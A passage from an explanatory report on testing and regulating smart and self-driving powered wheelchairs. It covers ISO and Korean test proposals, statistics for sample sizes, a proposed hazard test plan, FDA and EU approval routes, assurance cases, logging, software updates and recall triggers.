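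How much this will help most drivers depends on what the scope covers. Read strictly, the phrase "without human intervention" would exclude products such as LUCI's, which leave the steering to the driver, although the classification may have a low level for driver assistance. Fall detection doesn't appear in the scope.

Part 33 will collect general requirements for testing, reporting and safety across the series. ISO registered it in September 2025 (ISO, 2025) and lists it at the same stage as Part 34.

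### The Korean proposal

Ahn and Moon (2025), in *Study on standardization of robotic wheelchair*, suggest how automated driving could be tested. They build on work by South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety, which funded the study. The ministry sorts robotic wheelchairs into levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (fully autonomous). At the lower levels, the software controls steering or speed, and the user must watch the surroundings all the time. At the highest levels, it controls both, indoors and outdoors, and the user doesn't have to watch.

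Level numbers are not comparable across scales. LUCI rates its own system at level 2, but a system that only limits speed would probably count as level 1 in Korea.

In the test, the chair first maps the area. The tester then adds stationary obstacles, 18 cm in radius and 1.04 m tall, and moving ones of the same radius that are 1.40 m tall. The moving obstacles travel at 1.0 m/s along the chair's path, across it or diagonally. The chair drives itself to a target five times, and the tester records how long it takes and how far from the target it stops.

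Under Ahn and Moon's proposal, a run fails if it takes more than three times the estimated driving time. They also list collision avoidance and avoidance rates among the things to measure, but they give no pass mark and don't say that a contact fails the run. A chair that bumped an obstacle and still arrived in time could pass, depending on how a laboratory read the proposal. Any standard based on it should state that contact is a failure.

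Adding the obstacles after the mapping is a good idea, because the chair then has to detect them instead of relying on its map. The time limit is also useful, because a chair that freezes in front of every obstacle will exceed it. But the obstacles are very easy to detect. A round post 36 cm wide suits ultrasound as well as Langner's plastic cups did, and it is tall enough to cross the beam of almost any horizontal lidar. At 3.4 m, a scanner like AVD's would get four or five readings from it, but might get none from a table leg. The set has no curb, glass or table edge. The obstacles come from a Korean standard for indoor mobile robots, which may explain why nothing in the test could tip a chair over.

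The test also has no driver, although most smart wheelchairs on sale are steered by one. It therefore can't show how a chair responds to someone who keeps pushing the joystick toward a wall.

### How many clean runs are enough

Five runs are too few, whatever the obstacles are. If a chair fails a fraction p of the time, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually want to rule out any p for which that chance is below 5%, which gives

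p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A chair that fails 45% of the time would still get through five runs without a failure about one time in twenty. A chair that hits an obstacle on average one run in ten would do so 59% of the time.

| Failure rate to rule out (95% confidence) | Runs needed with no failure | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

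Makers should not be able to repeat a failed test until the chair happens to pass. The columns for one and two failures let the tester continue after a failure instead of starting again. If the 40th of 59 runs fails, the tester can continue to 93 runs and accept the chair if there is no second failure. The laboratory has to set this rule before testing starts, because the second chance to pass lowers the true confidence slightly below 95%.

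Even a 1% failure rate is high for obstacles a driver meets often. If a driver approaches 50 obstacles a day, the chair would miss one every other day on average, though an attentive driver would avoid most of those. Drop-offs, where one miss can kill, need at least 299 test runs.

The arithmetic holds only if the runs resemble real use. Driving 299 times at the same cardboard box in the same light shows only that the chair detects that box in that light. Pooling results from different obstacles can also hide a weakness. If a tester drives five times at each of 12 obstacles without a failure, the 60 runs show that the average failure rate for the set is below 5%, but the rate for any single obstacle could still be as high as 45%.

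### A test plan that goes further

A better test would keep a separate count for each kind of hazard. The runs below use a dummy in the seat and a remote control that holds the joystick toward the hazard, so the chair gets no help from a driver. A rope should catch the chair if it goes over an edge.

| Hazard | How the tester presents it | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Drop-off | 15 cm curb approached squarely, at 25° and in reverse; top of a staircase | 299 |
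| Glass | Clean glass door approached squarely and at 30° | 59 |
| Table edge | Tabletop whose legs stand outside the chair's path | 59 |
| Thin object | Matte black 5 cm pole; sloping chair leg | 59 |
| Smooth wall | Painted wall approached at 20° | 59 |
| Soft object | Child-sized dummy in a winter coat | 59 |
| Moving person | Dummy that comes out of a doorway at 1.3 m/s | 59 |

That makes 653 runs, which would take about 33 hours at three minutes each. A system that deliberately ignores tabletops, as LUCI's does, would fail the table-edge runs. Ignoring tabletops can be a reasonable design choice, but buyers should see the test result.

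The tester would vary the conditions from run to run:

- The speeds would be 2 km/h, 6 km/h and the chair's top speed.
- The surfaces would be polished light flooring, black tiles, dry tarmac and wet paving.
- The lighting would be darkness, ordinary room light and low sun shining into the sensors.

There are 36 combinations of these. Testing all seven hazards 59 times in each combination would take nearly 15,000 runs, which no maker would pay for. Rotating through the combinations covers each one about eight times for drop-offs and once or twice for the other hazards. This could still miss a fault that appears only on black tiles in low sun, so the tester should repeat any combination that produces a late stop or a near miss. The tester should also do some drop-off runs on a 6° descent, where the chair needs more room to stop.

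For each run, the tester should record the distance at which the chair first slowed and its speed at any contact. If the chair doesn't react to an obstacle, the fault is probably in the sensors, but if it reacts and stops too late, the fault is probably in the braking or the stopping-distance calculation. The contacts LUCI reported in its own tests, for example, were late stops.

False stops need a separate test and score. A chair that never moves also never fails to stop for an obstacle, so a single combined score could favour chairs that stop too often. For this test, the tester drives a route with no real danger in the way but many things the chair could wrongly detect as dangerous, such as an 80 cm doorway, shadows, wet leaves, a van ramp and a crowded lift. A second person, who can't see the chair's log, judges from video whether each stop was justified.

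If false stops occur at random, a 30 km test without one gives 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 10 km. The test takes ten hours at 3 km/h. At that rate, a driver who covers 411 km a year would have at most about 41 false stops. If 1% of the distance is on road crossings, fewer than one false stop every two years would happen in the road.

The tester should then cause faults deliberately, while the chair is driving toward an obstacle and again on an open floor. Cutting each sensor's cable and covering each sensor with film or a bag would extend the Part 14 tests to the obstacle sensing. The tester should also freeze the main computer, replay old sensor data and hold one motor's output on. For each fault, the tester should measure how far the chair travels before it reaches its safe state and check whether the driver gets a clear warning that the assistance has stopped.

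A cut cable has much the same effect every time, so a few test runs are enough. The effect of a frozen computer depends on whether it freezes before or after it has registered the obstacle, so the tester should freeze it at random moments in at least 59 runs.

An independent laboratory should choose the exact positions and some of the obstacles, and keep them secret from the maker until the test. Otherwise engineers can tune the software to the test set, as happened in effect with Haddad's cones. A software update can invalidate any of these results, so the laboratory should repeat the drop-off runs at least after every change to the sensing or braking software.

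Laboratory results apply to the chair as the laboratory set it up. A technician who delivers a smart wheelchair should therefore run a short version of the tests at the driver's home, with the driver's own bags, clamps and legrests in place. Driving at the doorframes, the table and the top step a few times each would take about an hour. So few runs would prove little statistically, but they would find a blocked sensor or a clamp that sticks out beyond the sensors' view.

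## Getting approval and watching the chair in use

A maker that has finished its laboratory tests still has to satisfy a regulator before it can sell the chair. The level of scrutiny depends on the country and on what the maker says the chair is for, and a chair that drives itself can receive less scrutiny than a plain joystick model.

### The American route: comparison with an older chair

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, with class III the highest. (For recalls, class I is the most serious.) The federal rule in eCFR's *Powered wheelchair* puts powered wheelchairs in class II. According to the FDA's *Product Classification*, the maker must file a 510(k), a notification in which it argues that the chair is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale. The older chair, called the predicate, must have the same intended use, and new technology must not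 raise different questions of safety.

The FDA clears such chairs routinely. RegDataLab's *ITI — Wheelchair, Powered Class II* lists 20 clearances between 27 March and 16 September 2026, about one every nine days. Innolitics' *Smart Electric Wheelchair* (2026) reproduces the FDA's letter to one of the makers, Shanghai Waylong, and the maker's summary. The summary compares the chair with its predicate on features from tyres to cushions but has no row for obstacle sensing or self-driving, so "smart" seems to be only a name. The maker did bench tests but no clinical study. The FDA cleared the chair for sale without a prescription, so no clinician has to check whether the buyer can drive it.

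The new chair stops in 1.4 m and the predicate in 1.2 m. The maker notes that a shorter stopping distance is safer, although its own chair has the longer one. The new chair probably takes longer to stop because it is faster, reaching 8.28 km/h against the predicate's 6.84 km/h. It brakes harder, with an average deceleration of 1.9 m/s² against 1.5 m/s². Comparison works well for this kind of difference, because the same test applies to both chairs, but it helps much less when the new chair does something the old one can't.

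Add-on sensors take a different regulatory route. Wheelchair accessories are in class I, and the examples in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Wheelchair accessory* (2011) include lapboards, crutch holders and blanket straps. Under the January 2025 text in FindLaw's *Wheelchair accessory*, most accessories need no 510(k) and are exempt from most of the FDA's manufacturing-quality rules. LUCI's *Testing and Validation Methods* (2021) puts the company's sensor kit in this group.

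Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical Medicine Devices* (2017), the maker of an exempt device must still file a 510(k) if the device has a new intended use or works by "a different fundamental scientific technology" from others of its type. A kit that rewrites joystick commands has little in common with a lapboard, so on a strict reading it might need one. LUCI evidently disagrees. On its reading, the FDA reviews obstacle sensing before sale if it comes built into the chair, but not if the driver buys it separately. LUCI says it analyses hazards in line with ISO 14971 and has had third parties review its methods, but a less careful company could claim the same exemption.

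### Does a self-driving chair have a path?

Todd Roberts, chief executive of ATDev, a Californian company developing autonomous wheelchairs, said that today's chairs have a regulatory roadmap but "self-driving, self-manipulating" ones do not (Wessling and Demaitre, 2026, *ATDev gives update on its journey building autonomous wheelchairs*).

The law has procedures for bringing a device to market even if it has no equivalent. Such a device goes into class III automatically, and its maker can apply for premarket approval with its own evidence of safety. The maker can also ask the FDA to put the device in a lower class through a De Novo request, which suits new devices of low or moderate risk. For a modest function, such as steering help while the driver holds the joystick, a 510(k) might be enough.

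If he means that nobody has written down what a manufacturer must prove about such a chair, he is largely right. The ISO draft on robotic wheelchairs is years from publication, and a joystick chair is a poor predicate (the existing device a new one is compared with) for software that must recognise a child on the floor.

Stair-climbing wheelchairs started in much the same position. The FDA first treated them as class III, and the early iBOT went through a trial with 20 users. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that the agency later eased regulation by moving them to class II with special controls, which are requirements written for the risks of one type of device. The first applicant did most of the work, and later ones had a list of requirements to follow. ATDev would probably be in the first applicant's position. Roberts expects to work with regulators on adapting the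 existing requirements, and the founders hope to have an FDA-regulated chair that insurers pay for within five years.

ATDev and LUCI are partners in a larger project, the Robotic Assistive Mobility and Manipulation Platform (RAMMP). According to Pittwire's *The next generation of wheelchairs can navigate curbs and hold beverages*, the US health research agency ARPA-H is giving the University of Pittsburgh up to $41.5 million over five years to lead it. In April 2026 the team showed a prototype that climbs curbs by lifting its wheels in turn, and its robotic arm opened doors and held a cup to the user's mouth. The FDA's entry for powered wheelchairs excludes chairs intended to climb stairs, so the agency may have to decide whether that exclusion covers chairs that climb curbs.

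HERL's *RAMMP* describes a virtual environment for safety testing that will hold a digital twin, a software copy of the chair. Simulation can run thousands of curb approaches without hurting anybody, but it can only reproduce sensor errors that somebody has modelled. A black tile in low sun may therefore make the chair miss a drop-off in the street even if it caused no trouble in the simulator. HERL's description includes no pass marks or number of physical trials. Roberts points out that a robot needs far higher reliability if its user can't press a stop button or move out of the way.

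### Europe and Britain: the maker signs for it

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, an ordinary powered wheelchair is in class I, the lowest risk class. One maker's declaration for its electric wheelchairs, held in the Danish assistive products database HMI-basen, cites Rule 13, which applies to powered devices that no other rule covers. The maker signs the declaration on its sole responsibility. For devices in higher classes, an outside organisation called a notified body must check the evidence. A class I device needs this check only if it is sterile, measures something or is a reusable surgical instrument. The maker of a class I device must still compile a technical file, manage risks and monitor the product after sale.

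Self-driving software does not by itself raise a wheelchair's class, because software that drives a device takes the class of that device. Health monitoring can raise it, because devices that monitor vital functions are generally in class IIa or above. A maker that added a heart-rate alarm to a wheelchair would therefore probably need a notified body.

Whether a wheelchair needs an outside check under the Medical Device Regulation also decides most of what the EU's AI Act requires. AI counts as high-risk if it is either a medical device or a safety component of one, and that device needs such a check. A class I wheelchair doesn't need one, so its AI isn't high-risk under this rule, however much of the driving the software does. The heart-rate alarm could trigger both the outside check and the AI Act's high-risk duties.

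As adopted in 2024, the Act applies its high-risk duties to such products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the date to 2 August 2028, so a maker in a higher class should check which date is in force. Since 2 August 2026, even a class I chair with a voice assistant has had to make clear to the driver that they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious.

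In the UK, the government's guidance *Medical devices* lists wheelchairs among the products that must carry a CE, UKCA or CE UKNI mark. As in the EU, makers of class I devices declare conformity themselves. Etac (2026) did so for a chair that an attendant pushes, and makers of powered chairs can do the same. The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain.

### The Strutt ev1c: wheelchair or consumer vehicle?

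All of these rules apply only to medical devices. Strutt, a Singapore company, sells two versions of a seated four-wheeled vehicle, the ev1 and the ev1c. TechRadar's *I rode in a self-driving powered wheelchair that avoids obstacles and people* describes the ev1c driving itself from room to room in a home it has mapped.

In its *FAQ*, Strutt calls the ev1 a consumer product that is "not classified or intended to be used as a medical device". The company also says there that the two versions differ mainly in when they get new features, so the statement presumably covers the ev1c too.

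A maker's statement of what a chair is for matters because US and EU law both define these products by their intended use. The US definition covers chairs "intended for medical purposes", which the FDA reads as providing mobility to people who have impairments and need an assistive device. EU law covers products intended to compensate for a disability. Regulators can look beyond a disclaimer, however. The FDA can also consider a product's design, its advertising and how the company sells it, and EU law counts promotional material as part of the intended purpose.

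Strutt gives mixed signals about whether its vehicle is meant for disabled people. The July 2026 edition of Strutt's *User Manual* lists everyday short-distance travel as the intended use and bars people whose physical or cognitive limitations prevent safe operation. The May edition described the vehicle as enhancing users' "independence and mobility", a phrase closer to the language of disability, though the change may be ordinary editing. But the July manual also explains how to transfer into the seat from the front or the side, and the frame has mounting holes that fit a common docking system for wheelchairs in vans. Strutt (2026) advertises a backrest with "superior spinal support", and the company took the vehicle to Naidex, a British disability show.

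A regulator could reasonably decide either way, and the decision matters because Waylong's joystick chair went through FDA review, while Strutt offers a faster vehicle that can drive itself as a consumer product outside that review. American vehicle rules probably don't fill the gap. Crowell, a law firm, writes that electric scooters with a top speed under 20 mph fall outside the federal safety standards for motor vehicles, and Strutt's limit is 8 mph. In Europe, the consumer label may subject the maker to a requirement that a class I wheelchair would avoid. From 20 January 2027, the EU's new Machinery Regulation is due to require an outside check of safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning.

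The manual also describes limits that a reviewer would want to ask about. Strutt allows driving to saved destinations only in private indoor spaces, and the driver must keep watching. The manual warns that the sensors may miss glass doors and step edges. In one assisted mode, the chair may reverse by itself if it finds no way forward, but its rear sensing is weaker when the seat is at its lowest setting. Strutt promises a controlled stop "before any contact occurs" in its American FAQ, but admits in its European FAQ that it cannot always guarantee a full stop in time, which is true of any chair.

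### Writing an assurance case

A manufacturer can use an assurance case to explain why a chair is safe at a staircase, which a clearance letter or self-declaration does not do. An assurance case is a structured argument that divides a claim into subclaims and attaches evidence to each. The FDA has recommended assurance cases for infusion pumps since 2014.

Suppose a maker wants to claim that its chair does not drive off curbs at up to 6 km/h. The first job is to make the claim precise enough to be wrong:

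*When the driver steers the chair, under its own power, toward a curb 5 to 20 cm deep at up to 6 km/h, on a slope of up to 6°, it stops before a wheel goes over the edge in at least 99% of approaches.*

The lower limit of 5 cm matters because a drop of two to four inches (5 to 10 cm) will flip most chairs, LUCI's chief executive told Fortune. Strutt's manual gives 5 cm as the highest step the ev1 can cross, but the chair's obstacle warning is specified to identify only dips at least 15 cm deep. The warning may therefore miss a 10 cm curb, which is higher than the chair can cross.

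The second job is to find subclaims that together make the claim true. An invented example chair stops from 6 km/h in 0.6 m on level ground, or about 1.1 m on a 6° descent. It travels another 0.33 m during the 0.2 s needed for sensing and computing, and a margin of 0.1 m brings the total to about 1.5 m.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Gap | Warning sign in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensors detect the edge when the nearest wheel is at least 1.5 m from it | 299 runs at a 15 cm curb, square, at 25° and in reverse, with no miss | Curbs of 5 to 14 cm; edges under snow or leaves | A jolt or tilt with no drop-off warning before it |
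| The chair stops within 1.5 m on slopes up to 6° | Brake tests with the heaviest permitted driver | Wet leaves; worn tyres | Stops get longer from month to month |
| A failed sensor limits the speed before the chair reaches an edge | Testers cut cables, cover sensors and freeze the computer | Partial dirt; two faults at once | One sensor disagrees with its neighbours for days |
| Drivers don't leave the override on by accident | Timer test; trial with 20 drivers | Drivers who press it out of habit | More overrides close to edges |
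| Each chair in use matches the one tested | Check at delivery; list of parts and software versions | Bags, clamps and later repairs | An unknown part or version in the log |

To test the argument, a reviewer should assume that every subclaim is true and look for a way the chair could still go over. The override has its own row because this test showed that perfect sensing doesn't help if the driver has switched it off. The test also shows that the claim doesn't cover a chair doing 10 km/h, so the maker has to cap the speed near edges or write a second claim. A stop that throws the driver onto the road would still satisfy the claim. Stopping from 6 km/h in 0.6 m takes an average deceleration of 2.3 m/s², so the full case needs a separate claim about the driver staying in the seat.

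For each gap, the maker must then run more tests, narrow the claim or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Here the missing tests on shallow curbs are cheap, but if the maker doesn't run them, it should limit the claim to 15 cm curbs.

Published evidence often supports less than it first appears to. LUCI's success rate of over 99% at test curbs allows for two failures in 250 attempts, and the true failure rate could then be as high as 2.5% (with 95% confidence). Even with no failures, it could be 1.2%. LUCI's figures therefore come close to the example claim but would not establish it. LUCI also defines its system's essential performance as causing no unintended motion and alerting the user to dangers it detects, which doesn't include stopping at the edge.

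The 99% target is modest. If 1,000 drivers each steer toward an unnoticed curb once a month (an invented rate), 120 chairs a year would go over the edge at a 1% failure rate. Showing a failure rate ten times lower takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, so some of the evidence has to come from chairs in use.

### What the chair should record

The software should log every time it slows or stops the chair. It should also record each sharp jolt or tilt and check whether a warning came first, because a missed curb triggers no intervention. With a log of interventions alone, the chair whose sensors miss the most hazards would look safest. For every event, the maker needs the speed, joystick commands and sensor distances from the preceding half minute, along with the seat height, whether the override was on, and the software version. The maker also needs the total distance driven, to turn event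 counts into rates.

Strutt says in its manual that it collects diagnostic logs and sensor data, and that it asks for consent before collecting more detailed data on the surroundings. Drivers should be able to get a copy of their log, because Strutt's terms make the operator solely responsible for safe use, and after an accident the log may be the driver's only evidence that the chair failed.

Logs don't record who got hurt, so the maker also has to collect reports from drivers, dealers and repairers. In the United States, the maker of a medical device has 30 days to tell the FDA about a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause one, and five working days if it must act urgently to prevent serious harm. The maker of a consumer product sold there reports to the Consumer Product Safety Commission instead, within 24 hours of learning of a serious hazard. The EU allows 15 days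 for a serious incident and 10 for a death, and Great Britain adopted similar deadlines in June 2025.

### Updates and repairs

The FDA tells makers in its clearance letters that they must review, approve and document every change to a device, even changes that need no new 510(k). Software changes can reach every chair overnight, so it makes sense to send them to a few chairs first. Strutt does something like this, offering trial features on the ev1 and adding them to the ev1c after validation.

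A staged release can reveal an increase in frequent faults but is likely to miss an increase in rare ones. Fifty chairs traveling the average distance for US drivers cover about 800 km in two weeks. If the old software made one false stop per 10 km, the maker would expect 80, and a doubling to 160 would be obvious. In the same two weeks, at the rate assumed above, the drivers would approach about 23 curbs they hadn't noticed. If the update doubled the share of these curbs that the chair missed from 1% to 2%, the most likely number of misses would still be zero. A staged release therefore can't replace repeating the laboratory's drop-off tests.

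ATDev's plans would make this harder. The company wants chairs to learn from each other and users to share new behaviours through something like an app store. Each shared behaviour is a software change that somebody has to test on the chair that receives it.

A repair can also mean that earlier test results no longer apply. New tyres change the stopping distance, and a bent bracket changes where a sensor points. After any repair to the seat, wheels, brakes or sensors, the technician should repeat the short delivery test at a real edge and record the parts fitted. Strutt's schedule includes cleaning the sensors before each use, checking the screws weekly and testing the brakes monthly. Many people who need a powered chair can't do these jobs themselves, so a plan that relies on these checks has to name the person who will do them.

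### When to recall

The maker should decide what will trigger a recall before the first sale, when no money is at stake. Waiting for statistical proof would take too long. Suppose the assurance case predicts one fall over an edge every two years across all the chairs sold. If that prediction were right, the chance of two or more falls in one year would be 9%, and the chance of three or more would be 1.4%. A maker that wanted to be sure the prediction was wrong would therefore wait until three drivers had been injured.

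| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| One chair goes over an edge in conditions the claim covers, and the cause lies in the design or software | Cap the speed of all affected chairs within a day, warn the drivers and start a recall |
| The same accident, but something specific to that chair caused it, such as a bag over a sensor | Fix the chair, then search the logs for others with the same problem |
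| The cause is still unknown after a week | Treat it as a shared fault until somebody shows otherwise |
| False stops or overrides rise sharply after an update | Return to the previous version and investigate |
| A supplier reports a bad batch of a part that stops or steers the chair | Recall the chairs that contain it, without waiting for an accident |

A speed cap is usually better than switching the sensing off, because some drivers can't drive safely without the sensing. In the United States, an over-the-air fix for the fault generally still counts as a recall if it reduces a risk to health, and the maker must report it to the FDA within 10 working days.

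The notice also has to reach whoever is driving the chair now. US medical devices must carry a unique identifier, which helps the maker find the affected models but not their current owners. Chairs get new owners, and Strutt's warranty, for example, excludes second-hand purchases, so a second owner has little reason to contact the company. A chair with a screen can show the notice each time it is switched on, until the driver or a helper confirms that they have read it.
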